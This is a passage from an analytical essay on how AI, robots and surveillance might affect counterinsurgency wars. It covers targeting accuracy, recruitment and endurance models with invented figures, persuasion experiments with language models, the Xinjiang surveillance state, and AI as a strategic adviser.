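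When insurgents are rare, even very accurate software can flag more innocent people than insurgents. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 500 are insurgents, and the software classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 495 insurgents and 995 innocent people, so two-thirds of those it flags are innocent. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent, it flags about 500 insurgents and 100 innocent people, and the innocent share falls to one-sixth.

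Egel and colleagues did not expect AI to revolutionise irregular war within a decade. One reason was a shortage of human analysts to interpret the data, a limit that superhuman AI would remove. Their other main reason, which still applies, was that data from poor and badly governed places may be scarce or corrupted, and insurgents can tamper with them. People who expect surveillance can also leave their phones at home. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that intelligence from human sources will still matter. As a former CIA case officer, he may be inclined to think so, but if two cousins discuss a plan only in a field, it is hard to learn about it except from one of them.

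Some people also have no settled allegiance for the software to discover. A farmer might store rifles for one side and sell food to the other while he waits to see who will win. Many of the former insurgents who joined the Sons of Iraq in 2007 could not have said a year earlier which side they would take, so no amount of data collected then could have shown it.

A very good AI could still make useful forecasts. It might estimate that the farmer has a 5 per cent chance of joining the insurgency if the army leaves him alone, and a 40 per cent chance if a raid kills his brother. That would be a good reason to cancel the raid but a poor reason to arrest the farmer, who has not joined anything, and whose relatives would know that. Egel and colleagues thought the data needed for such forecasts did not exist in 2019. An army that has occupied a country for years would have more of this data, though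 mostly about how people react to its earlier methods.

### The recruitment balance with better AI

The table uses the same recruitment balance as for Vietnam, again with invented numbers and 20,000 ordinary recruits a year. As before, *k* is the number of fighters removed and *b* is the number of recruits each removal provokes.

| Situation | *k* | *b* | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 0.7 | +5,000 |
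| Faster targeting doubles removals | 100,000 | 0.7 | −10,000 |
| Better identification, same number of removals | 50,000 | 0.2 | −20,000 |
| Both improvements | 100,000 | 0.2 | −60,000 |
| Faster targeting with more mistakes | 100,000 | 0.9 | +10,000 |
| Each removal provokes more than one recruit | 100,000 | 1.1 | +30,000 |

Better identification shrinks the insurgency twice as fast as doubling removals, and it needs no extra raids. Speed helps if accuracy keeps up, but if doubling removals pushes *b* above 0.8, the insurgency grows. If *b* stays above 1, extra speed and scale make it grow faster. At a *b* of 1.1, doubling removals from 50,000 would raise the insurgency's growth from 25,000 to 30,000 a year.

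A drop in *b* from 0.7 to 0.2 may be unrealistic. With better identification, an army makes fewer mistakes that drive people to join the guerrillas, but a guerrilla's brothers may want revenge even if the army killed the right man. If the dead man's comrades and relatives account for 0.4 of the 0.7, perfect identification can only reduce *b* to 0.4. Capturing people instead of killing them, or leaving minor figures alone, might reduce it further. No army has published a good measurement of *b*, so it is impossible to say which of these numbers is realistic.

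Insurgents would also adapt. *Obstructive Warfare* predicts that as AI makes it more dangerous to move in the open, both armies and armed groups will fight in and around cities and kill more civilians. That would probably raise *b* again. In Iraq, civilian deaths caused by the coalition led to more attacks mainly in the more urban districts.

The model may also understate the effect of a very large advantage, because it assumes that angry people can always find an insurgency to join. If AI identified nearly every fighter, recruiter and paymaster in a country, and troops or robots seized them all within a week, people who wanted revenge would have nobody to organise them. A similar lack of organisers may partly explain why the shelling of Chechen villages did not lead to more attacks. American raiders in Afghanistan never caught the entire Taliban network at once, partly because many of its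 leaders were in Pakistan. A sudden sweep would have the same problem wherever insurgents had a refuge across a border.

### Fewer casualties and longer wars

Robots could also lower the cost of the war for the strong side. In the endurance model, cutting that cost from 20 a year to 4 lets the strong side last 25 years instead of 5, which is longer than the 20 years the weak side can last.

Ukraine has gone a long way towards replacing soldiers with machines for dangerous work. George Washington University's *Ukraine Considering Robots In Place of Soldiers* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 Ukrainian forces stormed a position and took prisoners using only ground robots and drones, apparently for the first time. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that robots and drones had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each had saved a life. He surely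 overstated the number of lives saved, since most soldiers would have come back from such missions, but even a small fraction of 22,000 is a lot of people. One brigade hoped to replace a third of its soldiers with machines.

Cutting the cost of a war by four-fifths would be harder than cutting casualties by four-fifths, because lives are only part of the cost. If casualties make up half of the yearly cost of 20, a war without casualties would still cost 10 a year, and the strong side would last only 10 years. American losses in Afghanistan were very low by 2020, and the United States left anyway. Some people also have to be near enough to repair the robots and run the bases. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* points out that missiles and one-way attack drones can now hit support troops far behind the front line.

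### Whether the public likes wars without casualties

*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested how the risk to soldiers affects support for war. More than 3,000 Americans each read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned attack in Yemen. Each story paired one of three kinds of force (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with one of four aims. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

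People who read about drones supported the attack more than those who read about ground troops, whatever its aim, but the difference was small, about the same as that between men and women. Average support always fell between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". Support was highest for fighting terrorists who had attacked the United States and lower for saving a foreign government from its internal opponents, the aim closest to the American one in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The drones in the stories already removed all risk to Americans, so more advanced robots could not reduce that risk further.

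Even this small effect may be spurious, because participants may take the choice of drones as a clue about the war, such as how dangerous it would be to send troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three further experiments in which participants learned that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support was then the same for both.

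Results from other countries also give little reason to expect a surge of enthusiasm. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation that models a confrontation between major powers, found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for an intervention. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, found that people in every country were least supportive of weapons that kill without human supervision. Average support for these weapons fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, so most of these publics were not strongly opposed. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that American experiments often use terrorists as the targets, which may inflate approval.

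These studies mostly measure support for starting a war or using a weapon, but endurance depends on whether people will put up with a war for many years. A government may not need much support for that if voters hardly notice the war, so robots could matter more by keeping a war out of the news than by making it popular.

The dissertation also suggests that autonomous weapons might make governments more willing to start wars for reasons unrelated to polls. The weapons could improve the prospects of success, make war cheaper, and increase the political benefits of fighting. According to the dissertation, none of these effects is guaranteed and each would be marginal.

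Robots also do not protect a government from outrage over what its forces do to foreigners, and that outrage can reduce support for a war even when none of the government's own soldiers die. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes how sharply American support for the Iraq war fell in 2004, after CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

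But robots could ease the trade-off Merom described between protecting soldiers and sparing civilians. An army can afford to lose a cheap robot, so the robot can walk up to a suspicious car or hold its fire until someone shoots at it. Commanders who used robots this way could reduce both their own casualties and the number of people their violence drives to join the insurgents. They would have to accept losing many robots, but the RAND team worried that the Pentagon would keep adding features until each one was too expensive to lose.

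### Time without a settlement

The main objection to relying on endurance is that a foreign power fighting a cheap war can stay longer and still run out of time before reaching a settlement. If robots had made the war in Afghanistan cheap enough to continue until 2041, the Afghan government might well have fallen then instead of in 2021.

Extra time could make matters worse. In Biddle's account, a client ruler keeps his army weak partly because he is sure the foreign power will stay, and robots that cost that power little would make him surer. He could go on promoting loyal officers and ignoring corruption for another decade, and the foreign power would find it harder to threaten to leave.

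A longer stay could still help the foreign power. Insurgents who believed it could stay for 50 years might accept a deal, and supporters who had expected a quick victory might gradually leave them. A generation might also grow up under the new government and get used to it. South Korea was poor and badly governed in 1953, and American protection gave it decades to change. But its main enemy was across a defended border, and its own army did much of the fighting from early on. A foreign power that has to keep patrolling a hostile country with robots has avoided defeat, but it has not achieved its aim of a friendly government that can survive without it.

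### AI and cheap drones in insurgents' hands

The calculations so far assume that only the strong side gets better technology. Scharre (2026) thinks the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He describes the war with Iran as the country's first experience of a new era in which smaller states and non-state groups can "punch above their weight" and strike American forces well behind the front.

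Insurgents already use some of this technology. Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, write that both governments and rebels have fought with unmanned vehicles and algorithms in Myanmar and Sudan. In Libya in 2020, government-backed troops used an autonomous Turkish-made drone to attack retreating fighters, which may have been the first drone attack without human input.

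Export controls may slow the spread of these weapons but are unlikely to stop it. The U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes how Russia built its Lancet attack drones under sanctions, using smuggled Western parts that included Nvidia computing modules. By mid-2024 Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent of them hit their targets, which often cost several million dollars each. Russia is a large state with an arms industry, so an insurgent group could not easily copy it, but a state like Russia could give insurgents such drones. Egel and colleagues expected great powers to supply armed groups with AI tools as they do with conventional weapons, and thought these transfers would be hard to detect because software leaves no physical trace.

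The AI models themselves may be even harder to control. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that rivals can query the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems depend and use the answers to reproduce much of the models' reasoning, without breaking into the systems.

Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, see a benefit for the United States in unmanned systems that cost a tiny fraction of today's weapons and are good enough for their part of the job. They are considering a war against a major power, but low prices also help armed groups that could never afford an air force.

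In the endurance model, a fairly small improvement on the insurgents' side can cancel what the strong side gained:

| Situation | Strong side lasts | Weak side lasts | Who quits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 100/20 = 5 years | 1,000/50 = 20 years | Strong side |
| Robots cut the strong side's yearly cost to 4 | 100/4 = 25 years | 1,000/50 = 20 years | Weak side |
| Insurgent drones then raise that cost to 8 | 100/8 = 12.5 years | 1,000/50 = 20 years | Strong side |
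| Strong side's cost stays at 4, but insurgents use robots to halve their own | 100/4 = 25 years | 1,000/25 = 40 years | Strong side |

Insurgents could also use AI to find people. Egel and colleagues warned that face recognition and similar tools would make it harder for American special forces and their partners to stay hidden. The same tools could expose informers. If insurgents could identify tipsters by combining leaked phone data with camera footage, many people would stop calling.

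Cheap long-range drones might also let insurgents attack the strong side's homeland, which Mack's argument starts by assuming they cannot do. Such attacks would increase the strong side's losses, but they might also convince its public that its own survival was at stake, as the attacks of September 2001 did for many Americans. Insurgents who are winning because their opponent doesn't care very much about the war therefore have good reason to avoid attacking its homeland.

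### How large a lead would be enough

If insurgents or their sponsors had AI almost as good as the strong side's, much of the strong side's advantage would probably disappear, because the insurgents could use AI to deceive its sensors and could field robots of their own. The strong side's lead over the sponsor could matter more than its lead over the insurgents. Hanoi got most of its advanced weapons from other countries, and a future insurgency backed by China would likewise not need to train its own AI.

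A very large lead might work differently. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. OpenAI sells AI, but the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. If one state used superhuman AI to do decades of military research in a few years and kept the results secret, its opponents could not copy or buy what it had.

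The Taliban outlasted the United States despite an enormous American lead in destructive power. In 2001 the United States had satellites, stealth bombers and nuclear weapons, while the Taliban had rifles and pickup trucks. But throughout the war, the Americans knew far less than the Taliban about who was who in an Afghan village. A state that knew this better than the insurgents did would have an advantage that no foreign army had in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan, so the defeats there are weaker evidence about what it could do.

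A superhuman AI would still need a way to collect the information. Sensors might become small and cheap enough to watch every street, but they would still be better at recording what people did than at predicting what they would do next. The strong side's lead in AI would also have to last. If the insurgents' sponsor took five years to catch up, the strong side could use that time to arrest most of the insurgents it could reach. Lasting success would then depend on whether the government it left behind could deal with the next group, which might have similar AI.

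## Whether superhuman AI could change consent, allies and war aims

A foreign power that arrested nearly every insurgent would still need people to accept the government it left behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, would emphasise persuasion, command and intelligence tools in a list of the AI technologies that matter in unconventional war. He thinks the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan were almost entirely about winning hearts and minds. That goes a bit far, since the 14 North Vietnamese divisions that invaded in 1972 relied on force rather than persuasion. But the United States had plenty of firepower in both countries and was much worse at changing minds.

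### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults held text conversations with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive mix of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

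The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In the most persuasive setups, almost 30 per cent of the AI's claims were wrong, compared with 16 per cent overall.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It also raised about three times as much extra money for Save the Children as canvassers did, though their firm had spent seven years raising funds for the charity.

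Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 American election, in which chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots moved voters who supported the other candidate by about 2 to 4 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature.

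| What the persuader tried to change | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Views on policy (AI, 2025 experiments) | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42% left after a month, for one model |
| Views on policy (AI, 2026 experiments) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Views on policy (human persuaders, 2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |
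| Support for Trump or Harris (AI) | about 2 to 4 points | about a third left after a month |
| Donations out of a £1 bonus (AI, 2026) | 21 pence more | nothing detectable after about four and a half months |

An occupier needs people to support the new government for years, so it would have to keep repeating its case. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the effect is left a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect would eventually vary between about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. It could be larger, because the effect seems to fade more slowly after the first month, or smaller if people got tired of listening. These experiments did not test months of conversation about the same issue.

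Getting someone to act is different from changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

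This pattern could favour insurgents. In a district where most people resent the foreigners but few do anything about it, the insurgents only need to get sympathisers to act. The foreign power must change people's minds and then get them to do something far more dangerous than signing a petition, such as informing on a neighbour.

### Persuading people under occupation

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers in peaceful countries. In the election study, they also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People under occupation would have much better reasons to distrust the source.

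The closest test of persuasion by a hostile source is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot that the researchers introduced as either American or Chinese, although it was the same American model each time. People trusted the motives of the "Chinese" chatbot less beforehand, but it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one did. Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive either, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025).

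A warning about bias reduces AI's persuasiveness more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources slanted against their party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The warning cut the persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people argued back more.

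The two results are compatible, because the Chinese label told people where the chatbot came from, while the warning told them it was biased against their side. Insurgents would repeat a warning like that every day. Most of the effect remained despite the warning, so a foreign power might still persuade some people who dislike it. But suspecting that ChatGPT favours the other party is much milder than knowing that the chatbot's owner sent the soldiers who killed a relative.

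In Afghanistan, events seem to have mattered more than arguments. RAND's *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012) summarises a study by Arturo Munoz of American influence campaigns between 2001 and 2010. The campaigns were fairly effective at first, when Afghans hoped for peace and progress, but became less so as people lost faith in their government and grew tired of the occupation. The Americans never found a good answer to Taliban messages about civilian casualties. Even when they did everything right, people in contested areas doubted that a weak and corrupt government could protect them from the Taliban once the foreigners had left.

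AI could have corrected some of the mistakes Munoz found, such as overlooking religion and local politics. It could also test messages before anyone used them. PRISM (2026), an American journal of irregular warfare, presents a model that is meant to do this by estimating how well a message fits an audience's values and how credible the messenger is. But Afghans had good reason to fear being abandoned, and better wording would not have removed that reason.

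The simple theory of informing used for Iraq helps to explain this. In its invented starting case, people kept silent because their reasons to inform came to 5 and their reasons to stay silent came to 6, with 4 from local sympathy for the insurgents and 2 from the risk of punishment. If persuasion lowers sympathy to 2.5, the reasons to stay silent fall to 4.5 and people inform. If they then hear that the foreign troops are leaving, the risk of punishment might rise to 5, bringing the reasons to stay silent to 7.5, and they would go silent again.

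Munoz found that face-to-face meetings worked best. An AI would lose its speed advantage in spoken conversation, and most Afghan adults could not read long messages from it. But if it spoke good Pashto, it could talk to a million people at once and remember what each cared about, which no group of officers could do.

A campaign on that scale could also go badly wrong. Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) argues that AI will make influence campaigns faster and more powerful, but their long-term effects harder to predict. Inaccurate claims are an obvious danger, because villagers who catch a foreign power lying to them are less likely to trust its promises.

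These experiments tested existing models, so they cannot show what a superhuman persuader could do. The 2025 results suggest that making models ten times larger would add only about 1.6 points, though better training added more. A superhuman AI's advice might also be more useful on policy than on wording. For example, it might recommend that the foreign power release a popular prisoner or stop searching homes at night.

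### Persuading voters at home

A government could also use AI to persuade its own citizens that a war was worth continuing. In the endurance model, raising the value they put on the war's aim from 100 to 120 would keep the strong side fighting for six years instead of five. The gain is modest, but small changes in opinion could matter when a legislature is closely divided over a war.

The insurgents, their foreign sponsors and the domestic opposition could all use AI to argue for withdrawal. If everyone had equally persuasive AI, the effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then go to the companies that build the AI, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

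Honest arguments for a war are a normal part of democratic politics, even when an AI writes them, but large numbers of persuasive falsehoods are not. Merom found that lying about a war made the war's opponents fear for democracy, and a secret AI campaign aimed at voters would justify that fear.

### Courts, payments and services

Administration may be the political task that suits AI best. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that AI does well when data is plentiful and the goal is clear, and gives logistics and administration as examples. An AI could check that every soldier exists, pay each one directly by phone, and compare the price of each contract with the expected cost of the materials. It could also hear a land dispute in the local language within a day. During the American war, many Afghans took such disputes to Taliban judges because they were quicker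 and asked for fewer bribes than government judges.

Fairly simple technology has already exposed corruption in Afghanistan. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015), Michael Callen and James Long describe an experiment during the 2010 parliamentary election. They told officials at randomly chosen polling centres that researchers would photograph the vote totals and compare them with the official count. The announcement reduced theft of election materials by about 60 per cent and votes for candidates with ties to election officials by about 25 per cent. A superhuman auditor could presumably apply similar checks to almost everything a government does.

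But somebody in power has to want the corruption to stop. A client ruler may let his officers steal because it keeps them loyal, as Biddle argued. If an AI detected that one of his generals was pocketing the pay of 2,000 nonexistent soldiers, he would probably already know. He might use the evidence only against generals he distrusted, or find reasons to delay installing the system.

The foreign power could insist on the system, or pay the soldiers itself. The officers would then have less reason to keep the ruler in office, and the foreign power would be running more of the country. This would make it harder to leave behind a government that could manage on its own.

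Robots might change the ruler's incentives more than audits would. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, point out that autonomous forces would let authoritarian regimes depend less on soldiers who might turn against them. A client ruler could then have a capable army without fearing a coup. Suppose, using the invented figures for Afghanistan, that a robot army had the loyal army's 2 per cent yearly risk of a coup and the capable army's 10 per cent risk of defeat after an American withdrawal. The ruler's total risk would be about 12 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for a capable human army and 42 per cent for a loyal but weak one.

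This may be the best argument that AI could help with unreliable allies, but it depends on who controls the software. If the foreign power controls it, the ruler cannot be sure that his army will still work after a quarrel with that power. If one of his own officers does, that officer could carry out a coup alone. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers also has less reason to care what ordinary people think of him.

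Even an honest and efficient administration may not make people accept foreign rule, because they can gladly use its schools without wanting to be governed by it. In October 1958 de Gaulle announced a five-year plan to give Muslim Algerians more housing, schools, jobs and land. In July 1962 more than 99 per cent of Algerian voters chose independence. The plan came late, in the middle of a brutal war, so it was not a fair test of what good government could achieve.

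An AI court would also depend on the loser of a land case accepting the verdict or on someone evicting him, and he can easily dismiss a verdict from the occupier's machine. Local judges who used AI privately to check deeds and precedents might do better. *Beyond the Battlefield* (Beselga, 2026) argues that civilian AI used to administer rights and services after a conflict deserves as much attention as military AI. A mistake in a payment system can leave a family without food, and they may have nobody to appeal to.

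### Control without consent

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and nearly 190,000 informers in 1989, for a population of about 16 million. AI could listen to every call and read every message without most of those people, so a government could spend far less on coercion.

Superhuman AI could also make coercion more reliable. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not shoot. The regime collapsed within weeks. Robots would not hold back unless someone had programmed them to, which is the downside of Hill and Gerras's point about loyal forces.

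Research on China suggests that surveillance helps governments control people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology.

Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that as digital surveillance spread, Chinese local governments spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. He argues that a government has to keep nearly everyone fairly content when it cannot identify its opponents, but may arrest them instead once it can. If he is right, a client government with good surveillance might rely on it instead of providing honest courts and clinics.

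China has gone furthest in Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. From 2017 the authorities detained perhaps a million or more people. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and reported in 2019 that the system behind it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The attacks that killed hundreds of people in earlier years appear to have stopped. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

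Xinjiang shows that a state can control a hostile population for years with modern surveillance. But China also sent in huge numbers of police and had officials stay in people's homes, so the case doesn't show that software alone would be enough. China also intends to keep the territory, whereas a foreign power with a limited stake would have to pay for similar surveillance and policing in a country it meant to leave.

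Whether such control counts as success depends on the aim. It could not produce the representative government that Congress wanted for Afghanistan, because elections mean little when voters fear arrest for their opinions. But in 1964 the American aim was an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. A police state in Saigon with excellent surveillance might have met that aim, if it could have run the surveillance without American help and held off the North Vietnamese army.

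An enemy can also capture surveillance systems. When the Taliban took over in 2021, they seized American equipment for identifying people by their fingerprints and irises, and Afghans who had worked with the foreigners feared that the Taliban would use it to find them. An AI with a file on every citizen would be much more dangerous to leave behind.

Ruling this way would do enormous moral harm. Millions of people would live in permanent fear, innocent people would go to prison because of predictions they could not challenge, and there might be no soldiers or officials left who could refuse an order. A government that went to war to protect people's freedom would have taken away more of it than most of its enemies could have. The regime could also be very hard to remove.

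### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay say a decision needs data, a prediction, an action and judgement, which they define as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning makes predictions cheaper, and when something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, just as they buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. They therefore expect armies that use AI to need more human judgement.

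In a hypothetical example, an AI correctly predicts that a raid has an 80 per cent chance of catching a bomb-maker and a 30 per cent chance of turning a village against the army. If catching him is valued at 10 and turning the village is counted as a loss of 20, the raid's expected value is 8 − 6 = 2, and the army should go ahead. If turning the village is counted as a loss of 40, the expected value is 8 − 12 = −4, and the army should not. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the right decision depends on how much the village matters, which depends on what the war is for.

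Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks as follows:

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (mistakes in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They also expect opponents to adapt. If an army relies on AI predictions and human judgement, its enemies will try to corrupt its data, divide its allies and stir up moral controversy. Wars could then last longer and end less clearly. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes the same argument at greater length. Lindsay repeated it during the war with Iran in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), writing that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

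Gerras and Hill (2024) think it is a mistake to assume that human intuition will stay ahead of machines. They point out that experts develop good intuition only when their environment is predictable, they practise often and they quickly find out whether they were right. Firefighters usually have these conditions, but generals rarely do. In complicated and uncertain situations, even crude statistical formulas have often matched or beaten experts. Gerras and Hill want the military to test whether AI can outperform its best people.

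Gerras and Hill are right that nobody should base policy on the belief that human intuition is special. But the conditions they list are a problem for machines too. The United States has fought only a few long counterinsurgencies, each in a different country, and finding out what had worked took years. They answer that newer AI can learn from very few examples. That may help, but an AI that learned from simulated occupations could also learn the simulation's mistakes.

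Superhuman AI would affect the two parts of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument differently. They were writing about the machine learning of 2020, and they expected people to do better at strategy partly because machines performed badly with poor data and in unfamiliar situations. Superhuman AI would by definition reason better than people about these too. It could even help with judgement, for example by showing a president that his stated aim implies that the village is worth 40, not 20.

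The other part of the argument, about values, holds up better. No amount of intelligence can establish how many American lives a friendly government in Saigon was worth, because the answer depends on what people care about. An AI could work out what most voters would conclude after careful thought, but in a democracy the elected government is still supposed to make the choice and answer for it.

### Advice that leaders may not want

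A superhuman AI might be most valuable for advising a government not to start a war. In early 1965 it might have told Johnson that Hanoi would accept far heavier losses than his officials expected. An AI with a record of accurate forecasts would be hard to dismiss, and career concerns would not discourage it from giving unwelcome advice.

Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam despite warnings from human advisers. George Ball, the under secretary of state, told him in 1964 and 1965 that the United States would probably not win and would find it harder to leave once it had sent large numbers of troops. Johnson listened to Ball but went ahead, partly because he feared the political damage of losing South Vietnam. A better forecast from an AI would not have removed that fear. It might still have made a difference, because Ball was outnumbered by more optimistic advisers, and an AI could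 have shown in detail where they were wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts, but he doesn't expect it to stop officials from misunderstanding information or bending intelligence to suit a policy. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, he adds that the more a decision matters, the less people will want a machine alone to make it. A leader who dislikes the advice can also ask another model, or ask only how to win the war, not whether to fight it.

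AI might also help find a settlement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Tessler and colleagues had groups of British people discuss divisive political questions. The participants preferred group statements drafted by an AI to those written by human mediators. A superhuman mediator could compare thousands of possible agreements and might find one that both sides preferred to fighting.

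This would help most when the two sides have overlooked a possible deal. In December 2001 the possibility of a deal was already clear. Taliban leaders in Kandahar were discussing surrender with Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's incoming leader, when Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, publicly ruled out letting the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, live there freely. An AI could have warned that excluding the Taliban might lead to 20 more years of war, but three months after the attacks of September 2001, few American officials wanted to hear such a warning.

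Each side also has to believe that the other will keep its promises. Insurgents who disarm may have no protection if the government later arrests them, as Maliki's government did with some of the Sons of Iraq. AI could monitor a ceasefire and report violations within minutes, but someone would still have to punish them, and a foreign power that wants to withdraw is not a very convincing guarantor.

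### When machines help decide whom to kill

A lawful strike can still do political damage. It might anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement, divide an alliance or lose the cooperation of local people. Dan Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. No fixed rule covers the political risks, and Summers worries that people will have no time to consider them if AI proposes targets faster than anyone can question them. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as speed.

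Most of the harm he describes comes from bad decisions, which people also make. A superhuman AI might be better than a tired policy adviser at predicting that a strike would lose the army a village's cooperation. It could advise against strikes that a human would have approved, if its owners asked it to consider more than whether the target was valid.

It is less clear whether people would resent a killing more because a machine had chosen the target. A bereaved family might not care who made the decision. People in Afghanistan and Iraq blamed the foreigners for civilian deaths that humans had caused, so the anger does not depend on automation. But a machine cannot apologise convincingly or stand trial, and an army that answers a complaint by blaming the software may seem to think the dead did not deserve a person's attention. None of the wartime surveys there tested this, because people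 made the targeting decisions.

Allies may be more sensitive to automation than local people. An allied government that sends troops or lends airfields shares the blame for a bad strike, and it may have to explain to its parliament a decision that nobody in its own forces can reconstruct. If it cannot, it may withdraw its troops or its permission to use the airfields. The strong side would then have fewer partners and a weaker claim to be acting on behalf of others.

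There is a little more evidence about voters. Most of the publics in the nine-country survey were not strongly opposed to weapons that kill without human supervision. Opinion could change quickly after a disaster such as the bombing of the school in Minab, especially if investigators found that no human had looked at the target. A government might reduce the political damage by keeping a person responsible for each strike, but only if that person had enough time and information to reject the strike.
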